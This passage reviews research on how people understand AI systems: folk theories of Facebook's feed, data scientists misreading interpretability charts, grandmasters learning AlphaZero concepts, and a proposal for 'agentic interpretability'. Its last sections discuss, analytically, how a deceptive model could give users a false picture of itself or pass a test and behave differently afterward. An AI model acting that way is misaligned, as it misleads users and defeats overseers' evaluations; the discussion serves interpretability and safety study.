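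The people who knew about the filter had not been on Facebook longer than the others, and did not clearly have more friends. But they opened it an average of 27 times a day, compared with seven for the others, though a few very heavy users probably raised the higher average. They had all adjusted their feed's settings, and most had noticed the filter by comparing how often different friends appeared. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page, where they could see how many people each post reached, also knew about the filter. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with an algorithm, not just see its output, to learn that it exists. That is plausible, but people who already suspect a filter also have more reason to change their settings.

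Those who knew about the filter had theories about how it worked:

- The more a user likes or comments on a friend's posts, the more of them will appear.
- The feed has limited room, so if a user unfollows one person, another will take their place.
- Posts with many comments reach more people, so it helps to comment on one's own.

Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up message, and 21 of them said they had started trying to influence their feeds. Some liked more posts to keep certain friends visible, while others liked fewer because they expected each click to have consequences.

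Each theory predicts how the feed will respond to a change, so the researchers could in principle have scored its predictions, as in a counterfactual simulation. They did not, and users get too little feedback to do it themselves. A wrong theory can last a long time and affect other people. Eslami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users blocked new mothers who they thought posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually filled their feeds because they were popular with other users.

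### Data scientists and the tools meant to help them

Data scientists know they are dealing with a model and have tools for examining it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they studied a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a tool that fits generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results, so charts can show the whole model. The other five used SHAP, which explains a separate model by dividing the credit for each output among the model's features.

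The researchers had planted flaws in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at exactly 38. The charts showed the jump, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as questioning. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

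That participant had learned something true about the model and would have correctly predicted a higher output for a 38-year-old. As in the apartment-price experiments, being able to predict the model's output was not enough to recognize that the model was wrong.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, so they had absorbed some of what the charts showed. But they were no more likely to express suspicion of the model or the tool, and no less willing to put the model into use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready for use than not. At most 6 percent accurately described what the score on each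 type of chart meant, and about half did not understand it at all. A person who misreads the chart has a wrong mental model of the explanation, and is unlikely to form a correct mental model of the target from it.

People who felt surer of the charts also read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), so their confidence was partly justified. People with more experience had more doubts about the explanations and the model. Experience accounted for only about 3 to 7 percent of the variation in people's ratings (correlations of −0.17 and −0.27), although Kaur and colleagues call this relationship strong.

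The participants had experience with machine learning but not with this model. They spent an average of 44 minutes on the survey, and no real decision about the model depended on their answers. A data scientist who was responsible for a model's mistakes might examine it more carefully, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a longer study could find different behaviour.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

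The pilots and Facebook users had to work out much of their systems' behaviour for themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and humans do not. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. It combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible sequences of moves.

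Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which means that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. "Beak" is a concept because someone who learns what a beak is can use it to identify birds. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity. If z lists the activity at one layer for a given position, and v is a list of weights, then multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. For each concept, a program finds the v that

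minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small tends to set many weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. For a simple concept, the constraints might require every position that has the concept to score higher than every position that lacks it. Schut and colleagues were looking for ideas behind whole plans, so they used sequences of positions and the results of AlphaZero's search as well. The method can miss any concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

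They then filtered the concepts in two ways:

- **Novelty:** they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept only concepts with information that the human games lacked.
- **Teachability:** they tried to teach each concept to another AI program that did not already know it, and selected those that helped the program with a related task.

The teachability test saves grandmasters' time, but what helps a program learn may not help a human.

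Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side of the board, but AlphaZero moves its queen to start regrouping its pieces on the other side. Four of the world's best grandmasters worked on such puzzles before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. They saw examples but no definitions of the concepts, and all four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards.

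If the examples had taught the players nothing, and each was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved one time in 16. The result is good evidence that some people can learn from such a system, but results from four elite players can't show how much others would benefit, or whether a club player would benefit at all. The study compares each player's results with their own earlier ones, so practice may explain part of the gain. The puzzles also involve ideas that are unusual in human play, so a grandmaster who learned only to distrust the obvious move might have found more of AlphaZero's moves without grasping any particular concept.

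Another difficulty is that AlphaZero's move is usually also a very good one, so a player who finds it may have learned to predict AlphaZero or may simply have become better at chess. Only learning to predict AlphaZero would mean that the player had built a better mental model of it.

### A model that helps its user understand it

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves but could not ask it about them. People can talk to language models, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose making use of this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In agentic interpretability, an LLM holds a long conversation with a user, tracks what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user build a mental model of the LLM. It also offers explanations the user has not asked for. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine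 a system's internal workings.

They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quieter positions, coin a name for one of its own concepts, and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. They argue that without a picture of the user, a model has to guess what to explain or explain far too much. The pilots' experience supports the idea, because people can't ask about a gap they don't know they have. A tutor that noticed a pilot had never considered abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots could raise the subject.

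This is a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. A deceptive model could use the conversation to give the user a false picture of itself. The better it tracked the user's beliefs, the more easily it could tell them something they would accept. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may not be the right tool if a model deceives people successfully, and that inspective methods may be better for safety-critical work. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as a reason to develop the approach before that changed.

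They also suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to make its account fit what the researchers learned from the alterations, and a long conversation would give it more chances to contradict itself. But this works only if the researchers can interpret the alterations without the model's help. If they suppress a component and rely on the model to tell them what that component did, they have no independent way to check its account.

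Even an honest model could leave its user with a false sense of understanding. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations of its own answers made volunteers much more confident but barely more accurate. Training a model to maximise users' *feeling* that they understand it could make this problem worse.

The conversations are also hard to evaluate. The user's replies are part of the method, so no two conversations are the same and researchers can't easily repeat a comparison. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for some users, and measuring practical results such as whether developers find faults faster. They also propose that the model write a summary at the end, which people could check and correct, to address the worry that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine.

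Researchers could also test the user's mental model directly by asking the user, before and after the conversation, to predict the model's outputs in situations the conversation did not cover. A comparison group could spend the same time just trying the model out. Vafa and colleagues measured people's expectations after a single answer, and repeating such questions over months of ordinary use would show whether long exposure improves those expectations. A deceptive model could still pass if it matched its self-description during the test and behaved differently afterwards.
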